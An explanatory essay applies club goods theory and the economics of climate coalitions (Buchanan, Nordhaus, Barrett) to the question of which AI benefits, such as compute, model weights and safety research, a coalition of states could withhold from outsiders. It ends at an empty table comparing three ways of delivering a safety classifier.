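# Club goods theory and which AI benefits can be withheld from outsiders

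## Public goods, private goods and clubs

Club goods theory is a branch of economics about benefits that a group shares among its members and can deny to everyone else. In the standard example, the members of a swimming club split the cost of a pool and use a gate to keep other people out. The American economist James Buchanan gave the theory its modern form in 1965, and economists have since used it to study toll roads, military alliances and treaties. It also applies to coalitions of states that accept common obligations on artificial intelligence. Such a coalition may have things to share that other states want, such as chips, access to the best systems or the results of safety tests. If outsiders can get those things anyway, states have less reason to join the coalition or stay in it.

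Compute is the processing capacity of AI chips, owned or rented, that developers use to train and run models. A frontier model is one of the most capable AI models at a given date. Model weights are the numbers that make up a trained model, and whoever has them can run the model.

### Excludable and rival

A good is excludable if its holder can keep others from using it at acceptable cost. It is rival if one user's consumption leaves less for others. A good can have both properties, only one of them, or neither, which gives four classes.

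| | Excludable | Not excludable |
|---|---|---|
| **Rival** | Private good: a sandwich | Common-pool good: a crowded bridge with no toll |
| **Not rival** | Club good: a play in a theatre with empty seats | Public good: the beam of a lighthouse |

A sandwich is a private good because eating it leaves nothing for anyone else, and its holder can refuse to hand it over. A lighthouse is a public good because one ship's use of the beam takes nothing from the next ship, and the keeper can't withhold the light from a captain who hasn't paid. A theatre is a club good when it can admit one more person without loss to the audience but can also turn that person away at the door. A crowded bridge is a common-pool resource if each car slows the rest and nobody stops more cars from coming.

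The lighthouse, the theatre and the bridge are examples from McNutt (1998), *Public Goods & Club Goods*, an encyclopedia entry whose labels for the four boxes change from one table to the next. The field uses these terms loosely, so it helps to fix their meanings. A public good is neither excludable nor rival. A club good is one that members share and can exclude nonmembers from using, and it stays non-rival until it becomes crowded. Desmarais-Tremblay, in *Musgrave, Samuelson, and the crystallization of the standard rationale for public goods*, traces the two-part definition of a public good to Richard Musgrave in 1969 and the four-way table to a 1973 textbook by Musgrave and Musgrave, although textbooks tend to cite Paul Samuelson for the idea of a public good.

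Goods can move between these categories. A toll booth makes a bridge excludable. McNutt classifies a tolled bridge as a private good, though drivers still share it, while Fraser and Hollander, in *On Membership in Clubs*, count trunk roads as club goods. Traffic can also change a road's category by making it rival. The Fraser Institute's *Clubs and Externalities* describes a road that has room for every new driver until, past some point, each one slows everybody down, and this loss of quality or speed is called congestion.

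Because the definition includes the words "at acceptable cost", whether a good is excludable depends on how much it costs to exclude people. A lighthouse keeper could in principle chase every ship that used his light and bill it, but the light counts as non-excludable because the chase would cost more than the bills brought in. With a cheap enough way of chasing ships, the same light would be excludable.

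### The Samuelson gap

Samuelson set out his theory of public spending in a 1954 paper that is only two and a half pages long by the count in Pickhardt (2009), *Fifty Years after Samuelson's "The Pure Theory of Public Expenditure"*. He later described it as a mathematical treatment of ideas that Italian, Austrian and Scandinavian writers had worked on for 75 years. Someone buying a private good, such as sandwiches, keeps buying until the last one is worth to him what it costs. With a public good everybody gets the same units, so their values have to be added up. Samuelson's condition is that a community should keep adding units until the value of the last one, summed over all users, equals its cost. For example, if a streetlight costs 90 and each of ten households values it at 12, no household would buy it alone, but it is worth having because together they value it at 120.

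The rule leaves open how to raise the money. Each household does best if the other nine pay, since the light will shine on its door anyway. Enjoying a benefit without helping to pay for it is called free-riding. Desmarais-Tremblay finds the first clear English account of it in a 1939 footnote by Musgrave. Musgrave argued that when many people contribute, a cut by one of them barely affects the service and provokes no reprisal, but if everybody reasons this way, the service shrinks. Samuelson concluded that governments had to step in.

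Buchanan objected that this theory covered only the two ends of the scale. The best number of sharers is one person or one family for a private good and infinite for a pure public good. *An Economic Theory of Clubs* (Buchanan, 1965) calls the space between them "the awesome Samuelson gap". Most of what people share falls in this gap, including swimming pools and the communal bathrooms of European hotels.

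Buchanan closed the gap by classifying goods as a result of the analysis, where Samuelson had classified them at the start. He attached to every good X a number N, the number of people who share it, and let each person's satisfaction depend on both. This works even for shoes, since a pair is worth less to its owner the more people take turns wearing it. The economist then works out the best N for each good. A good is largely private if that number is small and has a lot of "publicness" if it is large.

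Two conditions describe a member who is content with his club. Write u for the satisfaction that a small increase brings him, f for what the increase costs him, and r for money:

- for the size of the facility, u_X / u_r = f_X / f_r
- for the size of the membership, u_N / u_r = f_N / f_r

In words, enlarging the pool slightly is worth exactly as much to him as it adds to his dues, and one more member bothers him as much as that member's contribution saves him. (Both sides of the second equation are normally negative.) Samuelson's condition follows from the first equation as long as the club breaks even on the last unit it adds. The reverse doesn't hold, because members' valuations can add up to the right total while some members pay more than the good is worth to them. As Buchanan pointed out, Samuelson's condition has no bearing on how large the group should be.

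### How many members

The membership condition can be illustrated with a shared facility that costs 100, split equally among n members. Each member also bears a crowding cost from jostling and waiting equal to n, which is 5 in a club of five and 20 in a club of twenty. Each member's total cost is 100/n + n.

| Members | Share of the cost | Crowding | Total per member |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 20 | 5 | 25 |
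| 10 | 10 | 10 | 20 |
| 20 | 5 | 20 | 25 |

The best size is ten members. In a club of about n members, a newcomer saves each member roughly 100/n² in dues, while the extra crowding is always 1. The two are equal when n = 10, so a newcomer leaves existing members better off below that size and worse off above it.

More generally, if the facility costs F and each member adds c to everyone's crowding, the best membership is the square root of F/c. The best club is therefore larger when the facility costs more or when each member adds less crowding. In the original example, the best membership would be twenty if the facility cost 400, or if each member added only a quarter as much crowding.

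Without crowding, the cost per member is just 100/n, which is 1 for a hundred members and 0.1 for a thousand, and it keeps falling as more people join. The best club therefore has no upper limit on its size. Buchanan reasoned that since another person takes nothing from the others and would presumably pay something, any finite group is smaller than it should be. As he put it, "The all-inclusive club remains too small".

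### How large a facility

So far the pool has had a fixed size, but a club also decides how large a pool to build. That decision and the choice of membership depend on each other, because more swimmers justify a larger pool, which in turn has room for more swimmers. Buchanan finds the best membership for a given facility size and the best facility size for a given membership, then looks for the combination that satisfies both conditions.

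Suppose the club in the example can build more than one pool and members spread out evenly, so that two pools halve the crowding and three cut it to a third. A second pool costs 60, because the pumps and changing rooms are already there. A third pool costs 200, because the land next door is expensive.

| Pools | Total cost | Best membership | Cost per member |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 10 | 20.0 |
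| 2 | 160 | 18 | 17.9 |
| 3 | 360 | 33 | 21.9 |

The best club available has two pools and eighteen members, but a club that adjusts one thing at a time may never reach it. Ten swimmers with one pool pay 20 each. If they admit an eleventh member without digging a second pool, each pays about 20.1. If they dig the second pool without admitting anyone, each pays 21. They can get below 18 only by digging the second pool and admitting more members.

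This example has a best club size because the third pool is so expensive. A weakness in Buchanan's theory is that a best size doesn't always exist. *Clubland Revisited*, a working paper from Louvain, works through the possible cases and finds that many have none. If every pool costs 100, then ten members with one pool, twenty with two and thirty with three all pay the same amount each, so none of these sizes is better than the others. If each further pool is cheaper than the last, or if people enjoy a bigger complex, the club should grow indefinitely. A finite best size generally requires unit costs that rise steeply enough with scale, or members who dislike large numbers even when there is plenty of room, as members of real clubs often do.

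The criticism is hard to answer. If a group can build more of a good at the same unit cost, it can respond to crowding by building more, so crowding gives it no lasting reason to exclude anyone. Crowding is a reason to exclude people in the short run, when capacity is fixed, as with a swimming pool that has already been dug. It is a permanent reason only where some input is truly scarce.

### Reasons to shut people out

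Buchanan gave two reasons for exclusion, crowding and the need to collect dues. *James Buchanan* (Marciano, 2021), a history of the idea drawn partly from Buchanan's unpublished papers, quotes his argument that people hesitate to share costs when they expect to enjoy the benefit as free riders. A gate solves this because people must pay to swim. Buchanan therefore called his work "a theory of optimal exclusion, as well as one of inclusion".

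The two reasons for exclusion have different implications for whom to turn away. A crowded club turns away people willing to pay the ordinary dues, because the crowding they add would hurt the other members more than their dues would help. An uncrowded club needs to be able to exclude people only so that they pay, and turning anyone away is a waste. Samuelson argued that one more ship using a lighthouse costs society nothing, so a fee that keeps even one ship away does harm, even if it only covers the light's expenses. Coase (1974) found "an element of paradox" in the argument that government has to run lighthouses because private firms can't charge for them, and that firms shouldn't be allowed to charge even if they could. The paradox is real for goods that never get crowded, because the exclusion that funds them also wastes some of their benefit.

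A club might also exclude someone to change his behaviour elsewhere. For example, a pool might refuse entry to anyone who lets his dog loose in the park, even if the pool is half empty and the dog's owner is willing to pay. Exclusion here is a penalty, rather than a way to limit crowding or collect dues, which are Buchanan's two purposes. The formula 100/n + n doesn't help in designing such a penalty because it doesn't include the behaviour of outsiders.

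### Where states differ from swimmers

Club theory is a sensible starting point for studying states because it deals with voluntary membership, and nobody can tax governments. According to Marciano, Buchanan wanted to do more than classify goods that fall between public and private. He objected that Samuelson's approach let an economist or a planner decide what each citizen should pay, and he designed clubs so that people would pay only what they were willing to pay. Buchanan noted in a footnote that the theory covers people who join for the benefits of a particular good but not those who join for the company of other members, as states sometimes do.

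The small number of states makes free riding somewhat harder, but it also makes it harder to divide them into clubs without leaving some badly off. Musgrave's free rider depended on going unnoticed in a large group. If five states share a cost of 100 and one stops paying, the others see their bills rise from 20 to 25 and know who is responsible. Buchanan likewise thought that people in small groups adapt to one another and are more likely to keep their commitments, whereas people in large groups take everyone else's behavior as given. The problem of dividing a small group appears in the single-pool example with fifteen people. Ten of them form the ideal club at a cost of 20 each, and the other five build their own pool at 25 each, for a total of 325. Clubs of seven and eight would lower the total to 313, but each of the ten insiders would have a higher cost and so no reason to agree. A few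 leftover people hardly matter among thousands of swimmers, but among a few dozen states the leftovers could be an important part of the world.

States are also unequal, whereas Buchanan's model of a shared swimming pool assumes identical members. *Clubland Revisited* drops that assumption and shows that no single membership suits both a keen golfer who wants a clear fairway and a man who joined on his doctor's advice and wants company at the bar. States can differ in more than their preferences, since one member may own most of the facility. That member's resignation would end the club, while an ordinary member's would only raise the dues slightly.

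The last difference is that states live under no common authority. Buchanan believed that exclusion was physically possible in almost every case, even for lighthouses and vaccines, given sufficiently flexible property law. A swimming club can rely on that law when it calls the police about a trespasser or sues a member who hasn't paid. A coalition of states has no police to call, so each member has to enforce its part of the exclusion with its own laws and officials, at its own expense. If one member fails to do so because enforcement costs too much or selling to outsiders is too profitable, the others can complain, retaliate or accept it.

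## How withholding a benefit can hold a coalition together

A coalition of states lasts only while its members do better inside than outside. Economists have studied this mostly for environmental treaties, because a country that burns less coal slows global warming for every country, including those that keep burning it. The same reasoning applies to any burdensome effort that benefits all states.

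### Ten states with nothing to withhold

Suppose each of ten states can contribute 10 units, and each contribution gives every state, including the contributor, a benefit worth 3 units. A state that contributes alone gives up 10 units and gets back 3, so none does. If all ten contribute, each gets back 30 units, a net gain of 20.

Now let states choose whether to join a coalition, whose members then decide together whether contributing is worth their while.

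| Contributors | Gain of each contributor | Gain of each state outside |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | −1 | 9 |
| 4 | 2 | 12 |
| 5 | 5 | 15 |
| 10 | 20 | (none outside) |

Three members would lose by contributing, so they do nothing. Four members gain 2 each. If one of the four leaves, the other three stop contributing and the leaver's gain drops from 2 to 0, so nobody leaves. A fifth state gets 12 outside without contributing and would get only 5 inside, so it stays out. The coalition stays at four, and the ten states together gain 80 instead of the 200 they could have gained. *International Environmental Agreements* (Carraro and Siniscalco, 1997), a review of this literature, also defines a stable coalition as one that no member gains by leaving and no nonmember gains by joining.

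The coalition's size depends only on how many states must contribute before each contributor gains more than its contribution costs. With a hundred states, the coalition would still have four members, although full cooperation would then be worth 290 to each state. Raising the value of the good can even shrink the coalition. If each contribution gave every state 4, three contributors would be enough for each to gain, and the coalition would shrink to three.

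The economist Scott Barrett (1994) showed in *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements* that the problem is general. He built two models of treaties that no third party can enforce. In one, which works roughly like the example, states decide once whether to sign. In the other, they interact repeatedly and can punish each other, but only with punishments they wouldn't later agree to call off. He concluded from both that when many countries share the resource, treaties can achieve little more than the countries would without cooperating.

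The four members might try paying outsiders to join. A fifth contribution would bring them 3 each, or 12 in all, and the fifth state needs a payment of only 7 to be as well off inside as outside. But if the founders split that payment equally, each ends up with 3.25 while the newcomer has 12. A founder that quit would also get 12, because the remaining four would still find it worthwhile to contribute, so each founder has a reason to quit. Carraro and Siniscalco report the same problem in the formal models, where payments enlarge a coalition only if some states have committed to cooperate beforehand.

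### A benefit for members only

Now suppose that members also share a benefit worth 8 to each of them, which they can withhold from outsiders. Joining then changes a state's payoff by 3 + 8 − 10 = +1, however many others have joined. All ten states therefore join and gain 28 each, while a state that left would get 27.

The benefit of 8 doesn't have to cover the whole cost of contributing. It only has to cover the 7 that a state loses by contributing on its own, since the state gets 3 back from its own effort. More generally, a state joins if

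b + p·e·w ≥ c

where b is its own gain from its contribution, c is the cost of that contribution and w is the value of the withheld benefit. The letter e stands for effective denial, the share of that value that a nonmember really loses. It falls below 1 if the good leaks out to nonmembers or if they can find a substitute. The letter p is the chance that members carry out the denial at all.

The margin in the example is thin. If members are 90% likely to go through with the denial, and it takes away 90% of the benefit, a state that stays out expects to lose 0.9 × 0.9 × 8, or about 6.5. That is less than 7, so it stays out. The smallest benefit that would bring it in rises quickly as p·e falls:

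| p·e | Smallest benefit that makes a state join |
|---|---|
| 100% | 7 |
| 75% | 9.3 |
| 50% | 14 |
| 25% | 28 |

The condition assumes that a state's decision doesn't change what the others contribute, which is true of the tenth state but not of the fourth in a coalition with nothing to withhold. It also assumes that the benefit already exists. If the 8 comes from pooling the efforts of many members, the first few states have nothing to offer one another, and the coalition may never start. Finally, joining has to mean contributing, because a state would prefer to sign, collect the 8 and do nothing if it could. *Climate treaties and the imperative of enforcement* (Barrett, 2008) argues that a treaty has to enforce both participation and compliance.

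### Nordhaus's climate club

The best-known use of this idea is a proposal in *Climate Clubs*, by the American economist William Nordhaus (2015). Nordhaus began with how little countries cut emissions when each acts only in its own interest. A country that suffers a tenth of the world's climate damage has reason to tax its emissions at only a tenth of the harm they do. Given countries' actual sizes, the average carbon price (the charge on a ton of carbon dioxide) would be about 12% of the efficient level.

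Members of his club commit to a minimum carbon price at home, through either a tax or tradable permits. They also put the same percentage tariff on all imports from nonmembers, so the withheld benefit is ordinary access to the members' markets. The tariff doesn't depend on how much carbon went into a product, because its purpose is to get countries to join, and a country's emissions do harm whether or not it exports the goods that caused them.

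Nordhaus tested the design on a model that divides the world economy into 15 regions, including the United States, the European Union, China, India, Russia and Japan. He tried four target carbon prices and eleven tariff rates from 0 to 10%, for a total of 44 versions of the club. Each target price equals the assumed global damage from a ton of carbon dioxide.

With no tariff, no region joins at any of the four prices. With a tariff, participation depends on how much the club asks of its members:

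| Target carbon price per ton | Regions that join, out of 15 | Cut in emissions if all join |
|---|---|---|
| $12.50 | All, from a tariff of about 2% | 9% |
| $25 | 9 at a 1% tariff; all from about 2% | 18% |
| $50 | About 3 at a 2% tariff; 13 at 6% | 36% |
| $100 | About 4 at a 9% tariff; not all even at 10% | 72% |

The $100 club fails because the cost of joining (c in the joining condition) rises steeply with the target price, while the cost of staying out (w) doesn't. For a country that bears a tenth of the damage, joining the $25 club means raising its carbon price from $2.50 to $25, and joining the $100 club means raising it from $10 to $100. Most countries prefer to pay the tariff. The club then has so few members that its tariff covers little of world trade, which weakens the penalty. At medium tariffs, the average carbon price across the world is lower under the $100 target than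 under the $50 one.

Nordhaus works through the case of the United States, with a $25 price and the other high-income countries already in. Joining without a tariff would leave it $8.2 billion a year worse off. With a 4% tariff, staying out would cost it $15.6 billion a year, while levying the tariff on the remaining outsiders as a member would gain it $36.7 billion. Counting all three amounts, joining would leave it $44.1 billion a year better off than staying out.

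Most of that sum is a reward for joining early, which disappears once there are no outsiders left to tax. The penalty alone would still be enough here, since $15.6 billion is more than $8.2 billion, but the margin can be much narrower. With every other region in the club and a tariff of 2%, staying out would cost the United States $10 billion a year.

Nordhaus also uses a stricter standard of stability, under which no group of countries can gain by joining or leaving together. Without exclusion, the ten-state example has no coalition that meets this standard. If four outsiders joined the original four together, they would get 14 each instead of 12, so the small coalition doesn't last. Bigger ones don't last either, because any single member gains by leaving. With the withheld benefit, all ten stay, since a group of two or more that left would do even worse than a single leaver. Of the 44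 versions of Nordhaus's model, 38 settled on a stable coalition, and the other six cycled among coalitions of similar size.

These results come from a model, and he presented them as an extended example rather than a draft treaty. Tripling the assumed cost of reducing emissions, or cutting it to a third, changed the results considerably, especially at $50 and $100.

### Why the tariff costs its users little

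Most sanctions hurt the states that impose them. When Europe restricts dealings with Russian energy companies, to take Nordhaus's example, European consumers pay more for energy. A small tariff can be an exception if the importer is a large customer. The tariff reduces what the importer buys, foreign producers cut their prices to keep some of the business, and the importing government collects the revenue. Its own consumers pay a bit more, but up to a certain rate the revenue and the lower foreign prices are worth more than that. So members gain by carrying out the threat, which makes it believable. (A ban on exports brings in no revenue, which matters for AI designs of this kind.)

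World trade becomes less efficient, though Nordhaus finds the loss small. With a $50 carbon price and a 6% tariff, the club gains $228 billion a year and the trade losses are $0.7 billion.

Those figures are based on the assumption that nonmembers don't retaliate. Nordhaus wanted governments to amend trade law to allow the penalty and forbid retaliation. In *Potential Challenges to a Climate Club* (2020), Shuting Pomerleau of the Niskanen Center, a Washington think tank, doubted that the costs would be so small. She argued that consumers in member countries would end up paying for the tariffs and that outsiders might impose tariffs of their own. She cited an official estimate that the tit-for-tat tariffs after January 2018 had lowered American output by about 0.3% by 2020. The amendments would also be hard to get, because members of the World Trade Organization (WTO) must generally treat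 one another's goods alike, and changing that rule requires every member to agree.

Farrokhi and Lashkaripour (2025), in *Can Trade Policy Mitigate Climate Change?*, later modeled a club whose nonmembers can retaliate with their own trade taxes, and found that it could still bring every country in. When every country joins, nobody pays the penalties. The highest carbon price at which this happens depends heavily on who starts the club. If the European Union and the United States are the founders, it is $53 a ton and global emissions fall by 18.6%. If China is a founder too, it is $89 and emissions fall by 28%, which is 68% of the reduction that an ideal worldwide carbon tax would bring. With the European Union as the only founder, the club achieves 33% of that ideal reduction.

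For comparison, Farrokhi and Lashkaripour calculated that border taxes based on the carbon content of imports, without a club, could achieve 3.4% of the ideal reduction. One reason is that these taxes use national averages for each industry, so a foreign firm that cuts its own emissions pays no less.

The estimate is a fairly good answer to the objection about retaliation, at least in economic terms, but it shows the most that a club could do. The founders in the model set the best possible penalties and apply them to everyone who stays out, whereas actual governments might exempt an ally or an important supplier.

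### Shared research as the withheld benefit

Members could also withhold knowledge. *R&D Cooperation and the Stability of International Environmental Agreements* (Carraro and Siniscalco, 1995) models an environmental treaty that every country would profit from but some would leave. The model ties this treaty to a joint research agreement that countries want to stay in. A country that leaves the treaty also loses its place in the research agreement, and this keeps countries in both. Economists use the term "issue linkage" for making one benefit conditional on cooperation in a different matter.

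The scheme depends on outsiders not getting the research anyway. In their later review, Carraro and Siniscalco add another difficulty, that members may not want everybody to join. Research lowers the costs of firms in member countries, which gives them an advantage over competitors that shrinks as more countries share it. Members may therefore do best with a group smaller than the number of countries willing to sign, which would shut out some countries that want to cooperate. A formula or a design works just as well when more people use it, but it gives each of them less competitive advantage, much like the crowding in Buchanan's swimming pool. In the ten-state example, a newcomer brings each existing member 3, so they'll want to admit it unless each loses more than 3 by sharing the benefit.

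States may not choose to link two issues, then. *Endogenous Strategic Issue Linkage in International Negotiations* (Carraro and Marchiori, 2003) examines the conditions under which states would vote for linkage before negotiations begin.

### Whether members would carry out the threat

The United States withdrew in 2001 from the Kyoto Protocol, the 1997 treaty that set emission limits for industrialized countries. In *Back to Kyoto?*, Buchner, Carraro and colleagues (2002) asked whether the European Union, Japan and the former Soviet Union could bring the United States back by offering joint research on condition that it cut its emissions. They used a model of six world regions in which some knowledge spreads to all regions and some reaches only the members of the research group. The size of the members-only part was the main unknown, so they tried six values between 0.1 and 1.5.

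Much of the plan worked. At values of 0.66 and above, all four regions were better off with both kinds of cooperation than under the status quo. At 0.2 and above, the United States preferred staying in the joint agreement to losing the research.

The last step was to check whether the other three would really shut the United States out if it refused to cut emissions, since they could instead share research with it and put up with its emissions. Over the period to 2010, all three preferred exclusion at only two of the six values, 0.2 and 0.66, and 0.2 was too low for the United States to want the deal. Over the period to 2050, the European Union preferred to keep the United States in the research group at every value. Buchner and colleagues concluded that the threat was unlikely to be credible.

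Even the one favorable case is weak support. The value 0.66 lies between two values at which all three regions preferred not to exclude, and their payoffs from exclusion jump up and down as the members-only share rises. This pattern looks more like numerical noise than an economic effect. Leaving trade in emission permits out of the model also favored the plan, because such trade would have made new technology less valuable to the United States.

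The threat fails because the United States spent the most on research. The other three had more to gain from American research than the United States had from theirs, and in the model what they gained from it was larger than the benefit of a somewhat cooler climate. Excluding the United States would therefore have left them worse off. In the joining condition, p would be close to zero here even if e and w were both large.

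Timing is part of the problem. Members threaten exclusion to influence a state's decision, but they have to carry out the threat after the state has refused to contribute. By then, excluding the state can't recover its contribution, and the members lose a partner as well. In the ten-state example, suppose each member loses 1 by denying an outsider the benefit. The threat is worth making before the outsider decides, because it could gain each member 3. Once the outsider has refused, members who carry out the threat still lose 1 each but gain nothing.

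Members might still withhold the benefit to deter the next state, or because their own law requires it. A tariff has the advantage that members profit as soon as they impose it, though Barrett warned that even trade restrictions strong enough to matter may lack credibility and legitimacy.

Sharing the research unconditionally doesn't solve the problem either. When Buchner and colleagues modeled the industrialized regions cooperating only on research, without emissions limits, the regions' economies grew faster and global emissions by 2050 were nearly 50% higher than if the other three had kept to their Kyoto targets. Much of that gap comes from dropping the targets, but the research did not make up for it.

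### Refusing a benefit and taking one away

Critics of climate cooperation point out that the agreements states have signed withheld nothing from those who stayed out. Kyoto is the usual example. In a lecture reported by IIASA, a research institute in Austria, Nordhaus said of Kyoto, "There were no penalties for dropping out." The Paris Agreement of 2015 is voluntary, and Pomerleau notes that the United States could leave it without penalty. When Nordhaus started his model with the countries that had binding Kyoto targets and set the tariff at zero, the coalition collapsed in every run.

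This history fits the first half of the theory, that coalitions with nothing to withhold stay small or do little. It is a weak test of the second half because a climate club with a tariff on nonmembers has remained a proposal. In April 2026, *A WTO-Compatible Climate Club that Solves our Climate Problem* was still setting out how states might build one within existing trade law. Treaties on other subjects provide some evidence. According to Nordhaus, Barrett's review of existing treaties found very few that got countries to do much more for a global public good than they would have done anyway, and those few included penalties from outside the treaty's subject.

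Penalties may be rare partly because a tariff takes away something outsiders already have, whereas a research group refuses them something they never had. Both count as w in the joining condition, so a state that cared only about the difference between being in and being out would treat them alike. Unlike exclusion from a research group, however, a tariff leaves a state that stays out worse off than it was before.

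Suppose the 8 in the ten-state example is the value of trade that all ten states already enjoy. If the other nine states contribute, a state that refuses to join gains 27 from their contributions and loses 8, so it is 19 better off than before the coalition existed. If only two states contribute, it gains 6 and loses 8, so it is 2 worse off. If the 8 were a new benefit instead, a state that refused to join two contributors would be 6 better off.

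Outsiders therefore have the most to complain about when the coalition is young and small. Similarly, Nordhaus finds that at modest carbon prices every region, even one that stays out and pays the tariff, prefers the club to no club, because it benefits from the members' lower emissions. Across all the versions with a tariff, however, regions ended up worse off in 12% of cases. South Africa and the former Soviet states he groups as Eurasia lost most often.

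Withdrawing an existing benefit also tends to be harder for members than withholding a new one. Their companies earn money from existing trade and will lobby to keep it, while few companies depend on sales that have never taken place. Existing access may also be a legal right, as market access is under WTO rules, whereas no state has a general right to join another's laboratory. But a state knows what its present trade is worth and may have built factories around it. It can only guess at the value of research not yet done, so a new benefit may have to look considerably larger to be as strong an incentive.

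A benefit that is new to a state when it joins a coalition can later become something it would lose if expelled. After ten years in a research group, for example, a state's laboratories and companies depend on the group.

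## How to tell whether an AI benefit can be withheld

A state deciding whether to join a coalition cares about what it would lose by staying out. In the joining condition, that loss depends on the benefit's value w, effective denial e, and the chance p that members carry out the denial. Knowing that a good is "excludable" isn't enough to determine e or p. Several writers have classified AI goods by excludability, and their reasons are more useful than the labels.

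### How others have sorted AI goods

*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim et al., 2024) argues that compute is both excludable and rival. Anyone who wants to use an AI chip has to own it or rent it from the owner, and the owner can always unplug it. Hackers may gain access, but the operator can remove them once it notices them. A chip also has a finite capacity, so two users can't have the same computing power at the same time. Published data and algorithms have neither property. Once people have downloaded a paper, they can copy it and pass it on for almost nothing, even if the original website deletes it. Laws against copying don't work well across borders, and the US government failed to restrict access to the RSA encryption algorithm in the 1970s.

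Sastry and colleagues rate the excludability of compute as high, algorithms as low, and data, talent and trained models as medium. They rate kinds of goods, but much of their reasoning concerns circumstances that people can change. Algorithms are hard to withhold once published, but a company can keep a training method secret, and Sastry and colleagues predict that leading developers will become more secretive. The medium rating for trained models looks like an average of two opposite cases, weights on the internet that almost anyone can get and weights on a well-guarded server that almost nobody can.

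Even the high grade for compute depends partly on how few suppliers there are. Sastry and colleagues note that TSMC makes most of the world's advanced AI chips, using machines that only ASML produces, and that this could change. If there were twenty suppliers, each chip would be just as easy to unplug, but a buyer refused by one supplier could go to another.

Zhang and Zhang (2026), in *Beyond Private or Public*, argue that corporate strategy determines how public a large language model is. They call these models quasi-public goods because a model can serve millions of people at little extra cost, while its developer can still restrict access. In their theory, a firm restricts access until the extra profit today equals what it gives up in future users, technology and reputation.

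Zhang and Zhang score five model families on an index. The non-excludability score is the average of one number for the license and one for pricing, so it depends heavily on how a developer charges for access. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini all get 0.30, the average of 0 for a proprietary license and 0.6 for having a free tier. If a developer dropped the free tier, its score would fall to 0.10 with no change in the technology. Zhang and Zhang nonetheless call the excludability of these models inherently high, which is hard to reconcile with their own theory.

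A free tier also doesn't show whether people in a particular country can open an account. Zhang and Zhang include geographic availability in a separate history of OpenAI's models, where it falls from 0.95 for GPT-2 to 0.45 for GPT-4, but they leave it out when comparing the five families. (In that history, the three component scores for GPT-2 average 0.98, but the paper reports 0.85.) Their theory is about how open a firm chooses to be toward its customers in general, whereas a coalition needs the firm to treat customers differently depending on which state they come from.

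Writers on collective action classify problems by excludability and rivalry. In *Collective Action on Artificial Intelligence*, de Neufville (2021) summarizes a review he wrote with Seth Baum and explains that individual and group interests are easiest to align when a good is excludable and non-rival. The group can then limit the good to those who have "in some sense" paid for it, and the supply doesn't run out. States in a coalition would do this by accepting its obligations. This approach takes the good's properties as given, but the people involved can often change them, for instance by publishing something or encrypting it.

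He also asks whether an outcome depends mainly on one actor or on contributions from many. Keeping a good from outsiders can depend on many actors. If developers in three member states each hold a similar model, any one of them can give outsiders access by releasing its model's weights.

In *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good*, Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues (2025) also consider how long a benefit can be withheld. They separate the knowledge that safety research produces, which spreads, from the compute, funding and talent that go into it, which are rival and excludable. Intellectual property law may hold back a new technique for a while, but they expect the technique to influence the whole field eventually. Part of their evidence is that AI researchers have usually posted their papers openly, a custom that laboratories could abandon.

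### Six questions

These classifications suggest asking six things about any benefit that a coalition might withhold:

1. Can the holder physically or technically stop nonmembers from using it?
2. Does a law allow this, and does a firm or a state hold the switch?
3. How fast does the good leak to nonmembers?
4. How soon can nonmembers replace it?
5. What does the denial cost the members?
6. Can members take access back after they have granted it?

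Economists disagree about whether law belongs in the definition of excludability. The economics website Econlib (2013) published a strict version of the technical view, in which a road is excludable even where the law forbids closing it, because closing it would be easy. The argument is that otherwise a government could make any good non-excludable by banning exclusion. The blog post *Excluding “Non-Excludable” Goods* (Economist Writing Every Day) instead counts laws and customs along with technology, so common land can become excludable through privatization.

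To withhold an AI benefit from outsiders, a coalition needs both the technical means and the legal power, and it can have one without the other. Kapczynski and Syed (2013), in *The Continuum of Excludability*, describe a medical checklist that could save more than 15,000 lives a year. Even with a strong patent, its inventor could collect little of that value, because he would have to track what doctors routinely do in private consulting rooms. Cloud companies, by contrast, can easily close the accounts of customers in a given country, but if the government has no legal power to order this, the company decides whether to do it.

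Who controls access therefore affects p. A firm that follows Zhang and Zhang's rule considers its own profits and ignores the coalition's treaty, so the government has to order it to exclude outsiders or make exclusion profitable.

Leakage and substitution can together greatly reduce what an outsider loses. Suppose members withhold the benefit worth 8 a year in the ten-state example for five years. A fifth of it leaks from the start, and after two years the outsider finds a substitute for the rest that is three-quarters as good. The outsider loses 6.4 in each of the first two years and a quarter of that, 1.6, in each of the next three. Its total loss is 17.6 out of a possible 40, so effective denial is 44%, even though members held back 80% of the good throughout. Even if members were certain to carry out the denial, the benefit would have to be worth about 16 a year, instead of 8, to outweigh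 the net cost of 7 that joining imposes.

How a good leaks depends on whether it is rival. Leakage of a rival good, such as chips, tends to grow gradually because each smuggled chip supplies only one more, so officials can try to keep it low. With a non-rival good, such as a file, a single leak may bring e close to zero, because whoever receives the file can copy it again until everybody has it.

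A good can also be free to everyone but useless to many people. *AI Systems as Digital Public Goods*, a United Nations University report (Stinckwich, Wong and colleagues, 2026), treats openness as a matter of degree. An openly licensed AI system can remain out of reach for people who lack the data, computing infrastructure and expertise to run it. The report's foreword adds that no AI system had yet gained formal recognition as a digital public good under the existing certification standard. A coalition may therefore be able to withhold most of a public good's value by withholding something people need to use it.

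What members lose by withholding a benefit also depends on whether it is rival, meaning that one person's use leaves less for others. If a member refuses to sell a chip to an outsider, the member can sell it to someone else. A formula is nonrival, so refusing to share it is pure waste, like keeping a ship from using a lighthouse. Bracha argues in *Give Us Back Our Tragedy* that, for intellectual property, the only possible justification for this waste is the incentive to produce more information. A coalition would have to justify it by the incentive it gives outsiders to join.

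Secrecy has other drawbacks. In Zhang and Zhang's model, a firm that closes itself off absorbs fewer ideas from others. Sastry and colleagues worry that rules against sharing information will mostly burden law-abiding people at home, while foreigners continue as before.

Taking access back matters because a coalition has to keep its members as well as attract them. Suppose the benefit in the ten-state example is a file that every state receives on joining. If the file keeps its value, a state can leave the next day, keep the file and save 7 a year. Regular updates for members only would help, but perhaps less than expected. If an old copy loses a quarter of its original value each year, a state that leaves loses 2 in the first year, then 4, then 6, then 8 in every later year. Because it saves 7 every year, its total savings exceed its total losses for almost twelve years, provided the others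 keep contributing.

### One safety classifier delivered in three ways

A safety classifier is a program that screens an AI model's inputs and outputs, for example to block requests for help making a nerve agent. Suppose a laboratory in a member state has built a good one. The laboratory could publish the method in a paper, offer the classifier's weights for download, or keep the weights on its own servers and let others send in text to check.

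| | Published method | Downloadable weights | Hosted service |
|---|---|---|---|
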